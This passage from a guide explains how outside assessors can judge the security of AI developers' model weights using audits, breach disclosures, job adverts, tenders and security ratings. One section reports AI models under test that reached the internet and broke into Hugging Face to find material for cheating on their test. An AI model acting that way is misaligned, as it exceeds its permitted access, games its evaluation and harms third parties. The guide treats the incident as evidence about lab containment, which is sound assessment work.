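An assessor could learn more by asking CNRS directly than from this arithmetic. A French decree of April 2022 requires public institutions to give their IT systems formal security approval. The assessor can ask whether Jean Zay has this approval, when it was granted and whether it covers the storage that researchers use for checkpoints.

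The audit office's own copy is also worth using, because French audit reports circulate on news sites and blogs, sometimes as extracts. The reference number on the cover (S2025-0193 for the CNRS report) makes the original easy to identify. The audited body's account is a poor substitute. CNRS (2025) announced the report under a headline about the Cour praising its "excellent management". The Cour praises parts of the management, but it calls security a major issue in the title of its IT chapter.

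### Bodies that look worse because someone looked

Audit offices don't choose their subjects at random. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Federal Information and Communication Technology* states that the office's reports rarely bring good news because of how it selects topics. The Cour des comptes chose the themes of its CNRS audit after a risk analysis. A collection of audit reports therefore contains more bad news than reports on a random sample of public bodies would, and it includes no private companies.

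This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two computing centres each have a 60% chance of a serious weakness and auditors examine only one of them. If it has a serious weakness, they report one 80% of the time. If it doesn't, they still report one 10% of the time, because they misjudge a harmless gap. The probabilities then work out as follows:

| Centre | Published result | Probability of a serious weakness |
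|---|---|---|
| Audited | Serious weakness | 92% |
| Audited | No serious weakness | 25% |
| Not audited | Nothing | 60% |

An assessor who only counted published weaknesses would rate the unexamined centre the same as one with a clean audit, although in this example the unexamined centre is more than twice as likely to have a serious weakness. If the audit is unfavourable, the audited centre has a 92% chance of a serious weakness, compared with 60% for the unexamined centre. The assessor would overstate this gap by treating the unexamined centre's chance as zero.

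If auditors tend to pick bodies where they already expect trouble, the assessor's starting estimate for the audited centre should be above 60%. But an assessor who knows why the auditors picked it, perhaps because of a publicised cyberattack, should not count that reason twice by raising the starting estimate and then treating the same reason as separate evidence.

The same distortion affects comparisons between countries. After Britain began checking its departments' answers independently, it published worse results than a government that still relies on questionnaires would have to publish. Those results are no reason to think British ministries are less secure than those of a country without independent checks.

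### State-linked companies outside published audits

An audit office's mandate usually depends on public ownership, control or money. The state's share in G42 is unclear, so an Emirati state auditor might have no authority over the group, or might examine it and send the report only to the government. The absence of a published audit is therefore almost no evidence for or against G42's security. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government body and so more likely to fall within a state auditor's mandate, but an assessor would still need to check whether that auditor publishes its reports.

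In SK Telecom's case, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection could examine how the science ministry chose the teams for its model programme and how it spent the money on processors. The report might show who owned the computers, which would help complete the custody map, but it would not examine the company's own defences. An audit of the French public investment bank's stake in Mistral would have a similar limitation.

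Of the running cases, Barcelona Supercomputing Center is the one where audit office reports could be most useful. Its owners include the Spanish and Catalan governments, so an assessor should search the publications of both Spain's Tribunal de Cuentas and Catalonia's Sindicatura de Comptes. A report on only the centre's accounts would add little, but one that examined access to MareNostrum 5 or the handling of research data would be better evidence about the internal ALIA checkpoints than the centre's basic ENS certificate. This is especially true if the fieldwork took place after the ALIA project began.

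## Interpreting breach disclosures and their absence

A disclosed breach is one of the few kinds of public evidence about how a state-backed developer's defences held up against a real attacker, and it can exist even if no auditor examines the developer. But some organisations don't notice breaches, or don't disclose the ones they notice. Before drawing a conclusion from a disclosure or its absence, an assessor has to consider how likely a breach at that developer was to become public.

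### From breach to public knowledge

An outsider usually learns of a breach only after an attacker has got in, the organisation has noticed, and somebody has told the public. Université Paris-Saclay's *Retour d’expérience cyberattaque* (2026), the French university's presentation on an attack it suffered, dates the first traces of the attackers to the evening of 5 August 2024. They scanned the network the next day and reached the storage systems on 7 August. Staff noticed nothing until 8 a.m. on Sunday 11 August, when they looked into an email fault. Two hours later they found that the servers were being encrypted.

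The university discovered the attackers after five and a half days because they encrypted its servers. Someone stealing model weights has no reason to encrypt anything. Copying leaves the originals in place, and if the thief uses a researcher's account, the transfer may look like ordinary work. An organisation that catches every ransomware attack could therefore still miss the theft of model weights.

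Paris-Saclay told CERT-FR, the French government's incident response centre, at noon the same day, and the CNIL, the data protection authority, the day after. Authorities usually keep such reports confidential, so they don't put a breach on the public record.

Outsiders sometimes disclose a security lapse before the developer does. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI left a private access key in a public code repository. The security firm GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found it could have queried the models, though that is not the same as copying their weights. A security consultant's LinkedIn post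 made the leak public, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Attackers also disclose breaches. The group that attacked Paris-Saclay released a sample of the stolen data in October 2024 and the full set in November, exposing 70,000 people who had applied for master's courses. Such claims need checking because attackers often include data from older leaks. ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026) counts 196 reported incidents involving data theft in 2025, but the agency could confirm the authenticity of only 80 of the claims. An assessor should record "claimed by the attacker" until the victim, an authority or an independent researcher confirms the claim.

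### What the law requires organisations to report

General breach laws mostly protect people's data and the continuity of services. The main European and Korean duties are as follows.

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |
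| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | A significant incident at an organisation the directive covers | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice | National authority or response centre; sometimes users of the service |
| Personal Information Protection Act (South Korea) | A leak of personal data | 72 hours | The people affected; also the data protection commission if the leak is large, sensitive or due to hacking |
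| Network Act (South Korea) | An intrusion into an online or telecoms provider's systems | 24 hours | Science ministry or the state internet security agency |

A thief could copy a model's weights without triggering any of the data protection duties, because weights are not normally personal data. Models that have memorised information about people are an exception. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer that loses such a model would have to work out whether a thief could extract personal data from it.

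NIS2 is broader, since the theft of any confidential data can count as an incident. But the duty to report applies only if the incident could severely disrupt the organisation's services, cause it severe financial loss or do considerable damage to others. The theft of a commercial laboratory's best model would probably qualify, but the theft of an internal ALIA checkpoint made between two public releases might not. For cloud and data centre providers, a 2024 EU regulation also counts the theft of the provider's own trade secrets as significant, but this might not cover a customer's weights, which would be the customer's secret.

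It also matters whether NIS2 covers the developer. It covers research organisations that aim to exploit their results commercially, but lets each country decide whether to include universities. As a directive, it needs national legislation to take effect, and that legislation has been slow. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* records that the French bill had only reached a special committee of the Assemblée nationale in September 2025. In Spain, the ENS decree separately requires public bodies to report incidents with a significant impact to the Centro Criptológico Nacional. Barcelona Supercomputing Center has a basic rating, so it might not consider the theft of a checkpoint significant.

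SK Telecom has a stricter reporting duty than most European developers. South Korea's Network Act covers intrusions whether or not the attacker takes personal data, so if hackers copied unreleased weights from the company's own systems, it should have to report the intrusion within a day. If an employee copied them using a valid password, that might not count as an intrusion.

American breach laws also deal mainly with personal data. Listed companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet, must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this rule does not cover a laboratory without listed securities. Some AI-specific rules go further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories of the European code of practice commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

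OpenAI's record illustrates how much disclosure can depend on the type of data taken. The public first learned of a breach at the company in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that a hacker had got into its internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual.

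In November 2025, by contrast, OpenAI itself announced a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations of API users among the exposed data. The technical discussions stolen in 2023 would be far more valuable to a rival laboratory than a list of email addresses. OpenAI may have become more open between 2023 and 2025, but two incidents that exposed such different information can't establish that.

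### How much silence should count

Suppose, as an illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has had a serious breach in the past few years, and no breach has become public. To interpret that absence, the assessor also needs to estimate the share of breaches the developer would detect and the share of detected breaches it would disclose.

If the developer detects half of its breaches and discloses 30% of those, a breach has a 15% chance of becoming public and an 85% chance of staying hidden. The chance that there was a breach, given the silence, is:

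(0.20 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80) = 0.17 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 17.5%

If the second developer detects 80% of breaches and discloses 70% of those, a breach has a 56% chance of becoming public. The same silence then lowers the estimated probability of a breach to 9.9%. Silence from the second developer is much stronger evidence that no breach occurred than silence from the first, because the second would probably have disclosed one.

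The same numbers can make a safer laboratory look worse. The last column of this table shows an open laboratory that is breached half as often as the other two.

| | Secretive laboratory | Open laboratory | Open laboratory, half as many breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that a breach becomes public | 15% | 56% | 56% |
| Chance of a breach that becomes public | 3% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
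| Chance of a breach, given silence | 17.5% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

The laboratory in the last column is half as likely as the secretive one to have had a breach, but almost twice as likely to have had one that became public. To have fewer public breaches than the secretive laboratory, it would need a breach rate below about 5.4%, roughly a quarter of the secretive laboratory's rate. Ranking the two by press coverage would usually put them in the wrong order.

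Delays in disclosure further weaken silence as evidence of security. Suppose the 20% chance of a breach consists of a 10% chance of one in the past year and a 10% chance of an earlier one, with no chance of both. If an earlier breach has a 56% chance of being public by now but a recent one only 10%, silence lowers the total to 14.3%. The chance of an earlier breach falls from 10% to 4.7%, but the chance of a recent one falls only to 9.6%. The absence of disclosures is therefore better evidence about 2024 than about the present.

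Silence about stolen weights should be even weaker evidence of security than silence about breaches in general, because a theft is harder to notice and the law may not require the developer to report it. If a developer would detect 30% of such thefts and disclose 20% of the ones it detected, only 6% would become public, and silence would lower an estimated 20% probability of theft to 19%.

For G42, the absence of breach disclosures is almost no evidence of security, because the group publishes so little and neither NIS2 nor the Korean laws cover its operations at home. For Barcelona Supercomputing Center, it is somewhat stronger evidence, because a public centre answers to more people and authorities, and a breach that stopped MareNostrum 5 would be hard to hide from its users. But an intruder could copy a checkpoint without causing an outage that users would notice.

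### The silence before SK Telecom's 2025 breach

The long absence of a breach disclosure from SK Telecom proved misleading. In April 2025 the company announced that attackers had stolen data about its subscribers' SIM cards. On 4 July, South Korea's science ministry published the final findings of a joint government and private investigation, which found 33 kinds of malware on 28 servers, the earliest installed in August 2021. The attackers took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data, including about 26.96 million subscriber identifiers. An assessor looking at SK Telecom in 2024 would have found no public sign of the intrusion, which had been under way for about three years.

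The company had come close to discovering the attackers. In February 2022 it investigated servers that were restarting abnormally and found malware on them, but did not report it, although the law required it to. It had also noticed signs of abnormal login attempts on a server used to manage the subscriber database, but staff checked only one of that server's six logs and missed the record of the attackers connecting. When the company found malware again on 18 April 2025, it took about 41 hours to report the intrusion, although the law allows only 24.

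The findings also show that "no evidence of theft" may cover only the period for which logs survive. Some of the infected servers held call records and phone identity numbers. Investigators found no sign that these had left the network between 3 December 2024 and 24 April 2025, the period for which firewall logs survived, but they could not tell whether any had left in the previous two and a half years. An assessor should ask how far back the logs go whenever an organisation reports that it found no evidence of theft.

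In August 2025 the data protection commission fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over the leak, which affected some 23 million users. The infected servers belonged to the mobile network, and the leak did not involve model weights. But the investigation found problems that could extend to the AI laboratory, such as administrators' passwords stored as plain text. It also found that the chief information security officer was responsible for the company's IT systems but not its telecoms network. An assessor could ask who is responsible for the security of the Haein cluster.

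How much the breach affects a claim about unreleased A.X weights depends on what the laboratory shares with the network business. Suppose 30% of companies whose AI laboratories would resist an OC3 attacker have had a failure this serious elsewhere in the business, compared with 45% of those whose laboratories would not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and an initial estimate of 20% that the laboratory would resist such an attacker falls to 14%. If the laboratory used the same administrator accounts as the infected servers, the 30% figure might be only 5%, and the estimate would fall below 3%. SK Telecom promised to spend 700 billion won on security over the five years after the breach, so either reduction should be smaller for a claim about late 2026, though the promise is weaker evidence than a later inspection would be.

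### Why public research bodies appear so often

Figures from the French agency ANSSI seem to suggest that research bodies are especially insecure. ANSSI counted 1,366 incidents in 2025, of which 34%, or about 460, were in education and research. Ministries and local government came second with 24%. ANSSI counts an incident only when it can confirm that a malicious actor succeeded in attacking the victim's systems, so its figures are more reliable than counts of unverified complaints.

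The ranking still can't be used to compare security. ANSSI warns that the sector contains many public bodies, which are more inclined to report incidents, even minor ones. If public bodies and companies suffered the same number of attacks, but public bodies reported 60% of theirs and companies 20%, public bodies would appear to suffer three times as many. The sector also includes schools, some with security so poor that attackers with limited skills broke in. An incident at a secondary school isn't evidence about the security of a national computing centre.

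Trends are just as easy to misread. The total rose from 831 in 2022 to 1,112 in 2023 and 1,361 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025. This growth may well reflect a growing threat, but better detection or a greater willingness to report would also produce a rise. Boulogne treated it as proof of a growing threat in a written question to the government, *Cybersécurité dans l'éducation nationale et l'enseignement supérieur*.

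One case in the French overview is closer to an AI developer's concerns. ANSSI learned that someone had compromised "resources of interest" at a French research institute, and it considers this a sign that attackers want to spy on research or secure access for later use. An assessor can use the case when estimating how often research institutes attract capable attackers, but not when judging a particular institute, because ANSSI does not name the one affected or describe the resources.

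Some public bodies publish far more than the law demands. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese state research institute, discovered an intrusion in February 2018 and published a report on it in July. The attackers got into staff email accounts and internal systems, and AIST warned that unpublished research information might have leaked along with personal data. The report is evidence that AIST's defences were weak in 2018 and that it was very candid about the breach. It is poor evidence about the security of AIST's AI supercomputer, ABCI, which began full operation that August, after the report was published.

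The Paris-Saclay presentation also openly reports that the attackers compromised the directory of user accounts and encrypted or erased the backups, and that it took three to five months to get the systems technically working again. The laboratories' own systems and staff computers were not affected. The attack is therefore evidence about the central IT department's security, not about the security of a checkpoint on a laboratory server, unless that server relied on the central directory for logins.

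The university has since segmented its network more strictly, adopted multi-factor authentication and installed monitoring software on its machines. As of May 2026, it was still working on offline backups and round-the-clock monitoring. Its defences are probably much better than in 2024, and better than those of some universities with no breach to report. An assessor who counts the old breach should also count these improvements, if someone outside the university can confirm them.

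### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed weight theft as of December 2025, but it mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed thefts offers only limited reassurance. If ten thefts had occurred and each independently had a 6% chance of becoming public, as in the example above, there would still be a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) that none was public.

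A case that comes close emerged in November 2026 and involved Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two intrusions by cybercriminals. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, attackers reached the company's research machines by breaking into the cloud provider that hosted them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to the company's updated notice of 9 November, the attackers gained access to some customers' secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights.

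It would be premature to call this the first confirmed theft of weights, because "access" doesn't establish that the attackers took a usable copy. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, also mentions the weights but describes them as incomplete, which could mean either a fragment of a file or a model still in training. A fragment might be useless, but a checkpoint saved halfway through training might run well. Greig refers only to "AI-related data", so anyone who searched that article for "weights" would miss its relevance. Fireworks hosts and adapts models for others, so even a confirmed theft would not show that an attacker had breached a leading laboratory.

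The case is, however, useful for the custody map, because the weights belonged to customers, Fireworks held them, and the attackers came in through a third company. Each customer could have had excellent security and still lost its model. A state-backed developer that uses such a host to customise an unpublished model takes the same risk, perhaps without knowing which cloud provider the host rents from.

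The first announcement also proved incomplete. In early October, Fireworks reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates Fireworks' notice about the second breach to 9 November, 16 days after the intrusion. For one customer, the software company Notion, the news got worse within a week. ua.news' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that on 2 November Fireworks first told its partners it believed only artificial test data was involved. On 6 November it warned of a possible leak of real customer records, and on 8 November it confirmed what the attackers had obtained, including users' conversations with Notion's AI.

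The most precise public information was again about personal data. Uber was another customer, and Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* describes its filings with several state attorneys general, which led to counts of exposed driving licences by state: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. There is no comparable public count of the affected models or list of the customers who owned them.

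### When models under test reach outside systems

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the model-sharing company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said the models had gained internet access while taking a test and had broken into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat.

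The OpenAI incident is evidence about containment, meaning whether a laboratory can keep a test from affecting the outside world. An assessor shouldn't record it as a weight theft, because nobody stole the weights. The controls that keep a model under test off the internet resemble those that keep a thief from sending out weights, but OpenAI may protect its weight storage much more strictly than its test machines. The incident should therefore greatly lower an assessor's estimate of how secure the test environment is, and only modestly lower the estimate for the weights.

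The evidence on OpenAI's candour is mixed. The company admitted that its models were at fault, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. But *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) relays a report that the company took ten days to inform Hugging Face, whose staff were meanwhile investigating an unknown attacker. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI. One of them, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, called for a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised to provide it but gave no date, and published a technical report in August.

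State-backed developers may have no cases of a model escaping from a hacking exercise to report because they don't run such exercises. If so, their clean record is not evidence of better containment.

The incident also affects Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose public ALIA files are on Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, which is mildly reassuring about the ALIA files, but the assessment was still under way when the company published its notice. Digital fingerprints published by the centre itself would be much better evidence of whether the files had been altered.

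### Getting more out of a disclosure

How an organisation discovered a breach and how long that took are often more informative than the fact that it occurred. The cases above differ widely on both.

| Case | How it came to light | Time before discovery | Connection to model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris-Saclay, 2024 | Staff investigated an email fault | Five and a half days | None reported |
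| SK Telecom, 2025 | The company found malware | More than three and a half years | None reported; infected servers belonged to the mobile network |
| xAI, 2025 | Outsiders found the key | Key still valid almost two months after the first alert | Access to private models, but not to their weights |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The company's own staff and AI tools | Days | No evidence of tampering with public models |
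| Fireworks AI, second intrusion, 2026 | The company detected it, according to 杨 | Same day | Access to customers' incomplete or unfinished weights |

Quick discovery of a breach is good evidence that an organisation monitors its systems well, but even same-day discovery may come too late to stop a thief who can copy an ALIA checkpoint in minutes. Discovery by an outsider is a worse sign, particularly if the organisation had been warned and did nothing.

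The assessor should record separate dates for when the attackers got in, when the organisation noticed, when it told the authorities and when it told the public. First notices tend to be the least complete, so it is worth returning to a case after a few months and recording which version of the notice supports each entry. A disclosure that specifies which systems the attackers could not reach, and how the investigators know, is much more useful than a general assurance that customer data is safe.

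If nothing is public, the assessor can ask the developer whether, in the past three years, anyone has gained unauthorised access to a system that stores unreleased weights, including through a supplier. A broader question, such as "Have you ever had a breach?", invites a reassuring answer about customer data. The assessor should also ask how long the developer keeps the logs for that system. If it deletes them after 90 days, even an honest developer can vouch for little more than the past three months.

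## Using job adverts, tenders and internet scans

Even a developer that never discloses a breach has to recruit staff, and it usually runs some servers that anyone on the internet can reach. If it is a public body, it must also advertise its larger contracts. An assessor can collect evidence from the job adverts, tenders and servers without the developer's help. Organisations rarely write job adverts or tenders to impress security assessors, so this evidence is less polished than a press release. But most of it concerns ordinary staff and systems rather than the storage that holds unreleased weights.

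### How to count security adverts

Researchers use job adverts to measure security investment because companies rarely publish what they spend. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) combines breach records with a large collection of online adverts. It argues that hiring is a strategic commitment, so recruiting security staff is one of the most substantive investments a firm can make, while recruiting lawyers and public relations staff after a breach is more symbolic. *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses adverts from more than 45,000 websites as an indicator of investment in AI tools for cybersecurity.

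The assessor counts a developer's adverts over a fixed period, such as twelve months, by saving its careers page once a month. Web archives can often supply earlier copies. A single copy can mislead because the number of open adverts depends on how long each one stays up. If two developers each post two security adverts a month, but one leaves them up for six months and the other for one, the first will have about twelve open on any given day and the second about two.

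The assessor then removes duplicates, using reference numbers where they exist, and sorts the adverts by type of role. The most useful types are security leadership, detection and response, insider risk, hardware and protection of weights. Titles alone aren't enough to sort them. The April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Join our team* includes a sales job, account executive for "Digital Native Business & Cybersecurity", and an engineering job on cybersecurity products. Neither involves protecting Anthropic's own systems. No title on the page mentions model weights, but Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes a team that designs the cryptography protecting the company's weights and the authentication for its training infrastructure.

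The last step is to divide by headcount. Dividing by the total number of adverts is easier, since both figures come from the same page, but that ratio changes whenever other departments grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in about a year. If a company kept 20 security adverts open while sales hiring pushed its total from 250 to 436, the security share would fall from 8% to under 5%.

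### Counts for Anthropic, G42 and Barcelona

| Type of role | Anthropic, 23 April 2026 | G42 group, August 2024 to November 2025 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, January 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and governance | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Detection and response | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Insider risk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Software security, including protection of weights | 3 | 1 | 0 |
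| Physical security and crisis management | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **23** | **8** | **1** |
| Source of the count | Whole careers page on one day | Adverts that searches found | Adverts that searches found |

The totals can't be compared because Anthropic's figure comes from a complete list of about 436 jobs, while the other two are minimums from incomplete searches over more than a year. Classifying the jobs also involves judgement. For example, one of Anthropic's four governance roles manages the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, which may be in other people's software as well as Anthropic's own.

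Only Anthropic's count is complete enough to divide by headcount. The *Anthropic* page on the job aggregator Jobera listed "3k+ employees" in May 2026, which would mean at most about eight open security adverts per 1,000 staff. Jobera is a weak source, and its figures are inconsistent. It reports that adverts stay up for 18 days on average, but its 393 open jobs and 95 new ones that month would imply about four months.

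Most of G42's eight adverts came from Core42, its cloud company. The roles advertised include a chief information security officer, a security operations specialist and an engineer for secure software pipelines. The count overstates G42's hiring for its own security, because Core42's *Senior Security Architect* (2025) is for a job securing products that the company sells.

Barcelona's count depends even more on what the assessor includes. Searches found six security adverts, but only Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Junior Unix/Linux Network and Security Engineer*, which closed in January 2025, is clearly for someone who would help run the centre's own defences. Two are for security researchers, including the centre's *AI Cybersecurity Data-Centric Security Researcher (R3)* (2026). Another two are for engineers who would build protected environments for sensitive research data, including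 the centre's *Senior Research Engineer on Secure Processing Environments (RE3)*. The sixth, for a security analyst for research infrastructure at the AI Institute, could be either a research or a defence role.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center probably published far more adverts than the searches covered. The reference for its *Research Engineer* advert, which closed on 2 January 2025, begins with 871_24. If the centre numbers its adverts in sequence each year, it issued at least 871 for 2024. Adverts numbered 184 and 348 closed in March and May 2025, which fits that pattern. The reference for the junior engineer advert contains OP, presumably for the operations department, so asking the centre for every advert with that code would be the quickest way to improve the count.

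The types of role advertised are more informative than the totals. SL3 includes an insider threat programme, and Anthropic was recruiting an insider risk investigator. Suppose that in any year half of the laboratories that would resist an OC3 attacker advertise such a job, compared with 30% of those that wouldn't. Finding an advert then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and would raise the estimated probability that a laboratory would resist such an attacker from 20% to 29%. Finding none after reading every advert would lower it from 20% to 15%. If the search would find only a third of such adverts, as may be the case for G42, finding none would lower it only to 19%.

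An Anthropic advert for a firmware security role lists confidential computing among the experience that strong candidates may have. RAND expects this technology at SL4, one of its higher security levels, where it is available. The advert is evidence that Anthropic is interested in confidential computing, but not that it uses it to protect weights.

### Growth, turnover or an unfilled gap

An advert may mean that a security team is growing, that someone has left, or that nobody is doing the job. A team of 100 that loses 15 people a year must recruit 15 to stay the same size, while a team of five needs to recruit only five to double. Counting adverts would suggest that the larger team is investing three times as much, although only the smaller one is growing. Denain and Hutcheson add that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

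Core42 (2024) advertised for a chief information security officer. A job board dated the advert to 5 December, and it was still on the company's careers site in February 2025. The post may have been new, since G42 had created Core42 by merging three businesses. Alternatively, the previous officer may have left, or the company may have been operating without one. A later announcement of an appointment, or a former officer's public career history, could show which is true. Another advert, Core42's *Manager* (2024), for a cyber defence manager, showed zero openings two months after its posting date, so the company had probably filled or cancelled the job.

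Some adverts stay up for more than a year. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) first appeared in January 2025 and was still live 19 months later. The company may hire several people through it or may have failed to find anyone suitable. *Anthropic · Security Engineer*, a page on the aggregator Fast AI Jobs, dates what looks like the same advert to May 2026 and counts only five security engineering jobs at the company. Anyone relying on the aggregator would have missed most of the security roles and mistaken an old vacancy for a new one.

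A sudden rise in adverts for security staff can be a sign of a recent breach. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) found that firms significantly increased their demand for security workers in the quarters after a breach. *STRisk* (2024), a study of breach prediction, reviews earlier work in which firms that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of a breach. As with certificates, the likely reason is that firms under attack have more cause to invest. An assessor who sees a jump in security hiring should check for a recent incident before treating the jump as a sign of better security.

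Some security jobs are never advertised. A government can second civil servants from its cybersecurity agency to a developer it backs without either side needing to advertise. A parent company can also provide the security team. Denain and Hutcheson found little about sales in Google DeepMind's adverts because Google's existing sales organisation handles Gemini, and Google may also handle much of DeepMind's security. Core42's *Engineer* (2024) describes a security centre that serves both the company and its clients. A G42 company that trains models might rely on that centre and advertise no security jobs of its own.

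Job adverts can help with this problem because employers often describe in them who is responsible for what. According to Core42, its security chief reports to the chief legal officer, and the company provides common cloud infrastructure for G42's businesses. G42's *Senior Director* advert refers to security leads across the group's operating companies. An assessor can use these details to work out whom to ask about the Jais weights, but the adverts don't show how well the weights are protected.

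### What public contracts reveal

A public body that outsources its security may advertise few security jobs but publish a contract notice. The notice usually lists the service, its estimated value and the planned dates, and a later notice usually names the winner. British public bodies publish notices on the government site Find a Tender, and public bodies in the EU publish those for larger contracts in an EU-wide database.

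In August 2026, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, published a notice about a managed detection and response service with a security operations centre, a team that watches for intruders and responds to them (UKRI, 2026). The provider would work with the existing cybersecurity team at the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that runs several national laboratories and the Hartree supercomputing centre. *UKRI-6251 Cyber Security*, a page on the tender-tracking site Stotles, lists a value of £1.25 million and a closing date of 11 September 2026.

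The notice is good evidence that STFC has a security team and wants outside help with monitoring. It doesn't show that the help is in place, because it is a preliminary notice to find out what suppliers could offer, not a contract. It also doesn't show whether the service would cover a particular computing cluster. An assessor should record the outside help as "planned" and look for an award notice later.

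In April 2026, UKRI (2026) announced a contract to continue an existing detection and response service, so the August notice doesn't mean that nobody was watching UKRI's systems. The plans in these notices can also change. UKRI (2025) announced a £135,720 extension of a study on security operations, due to start on 1 October 2025, but a later notice (UKRI, 2025) put the value at £101,050 and the start at 16 December.

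Barcelona Supercomputing Center's most recent notices concern physical security. In August 2025, the center awarded €404,930 for guards and the maintenance of electronic security systems at its sites (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2025). The official gazette records only one bid, but this may not indicate weak competition, because the award was probably a contract extension for which only the existing contractor would have been expected to bid. The file number begins with PR1, and the number on a July 2026 notice for the same service begins with PR2 (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2026). PR probably stands for *prórroga*, Spanish for "extension".

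The value of the 2025 award gives a rough idea of how much guarding it could buy. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost €219,000 at an assumed €25 an hour. If the award covers one year, it would pay for fewer than two such posts, even if none of it went on maintenance. That may be enough for a research centre, and this one has never claimed to meet SL5.

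Searching tenders for the word "cybersecurity" can produce irrelevant notices and miss relevant ones. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Anuncio de licitación* (2024) covers cybersecurity mechanisms for ASCENDER, a software platform, so the money went into a research product rather than the centre's own defences. The title of Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Anuncio de licitación* (2019), for a two-year contract worth €34,950, refers only to maintaining security equipment. An assessor has to open the conditions, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Pliego de Cláusulas Administrativas Particulares*, to learn that the equipment is the firewall. Almost every organisation of this size has a firewall, so this should hardly change an estimate of the centre's security.

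A contract for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, would be better evidence. In one notice for such tests, City of Edinburgh Council specified that suppliers would examine individual components and complete systems. Searches found no similar notice from a public AI or supercomputing body. That is weak evidence that these bodies don't run tests, because a body can use its own staff or include tests in a larger contract with a vague title. If a notice exists, the assessor can ask when the last test took place and whether it included checkpoint storage.

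Private companies don't publish equivalent tenders. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably buy guards, monitoring and penetration tests, but they don't have to disclose the price or the supplier, and G42 and SK Telecom normally don't have to either. A comparison based on tenders would therefore make Barcelona look either more active than the companies, because its contracts are public, or more modest, because readers can see its small budgets but not the companies' budgets.

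### Security ratings and how well they predict breaches

Rating companies such as BitSight score organisations on what is visible from the internet, including exposed services, badly configured domain names, expired certificates and signs of infected computers. An assessor should use published ratings and data that others have collected rather than probe a developer's servers, which can be illegal and which the developer may reasonably treat as an attack.

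*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known test of this approach. It used 258 externally measurable features of organisations' networks to forecast which organisations would have a security incident. The features covered poor management, such as untrusted certificates, and malicious activity, such as spam sent from the network. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. Poor management predicted little by itself but improved the forecasts when combined with the other features.

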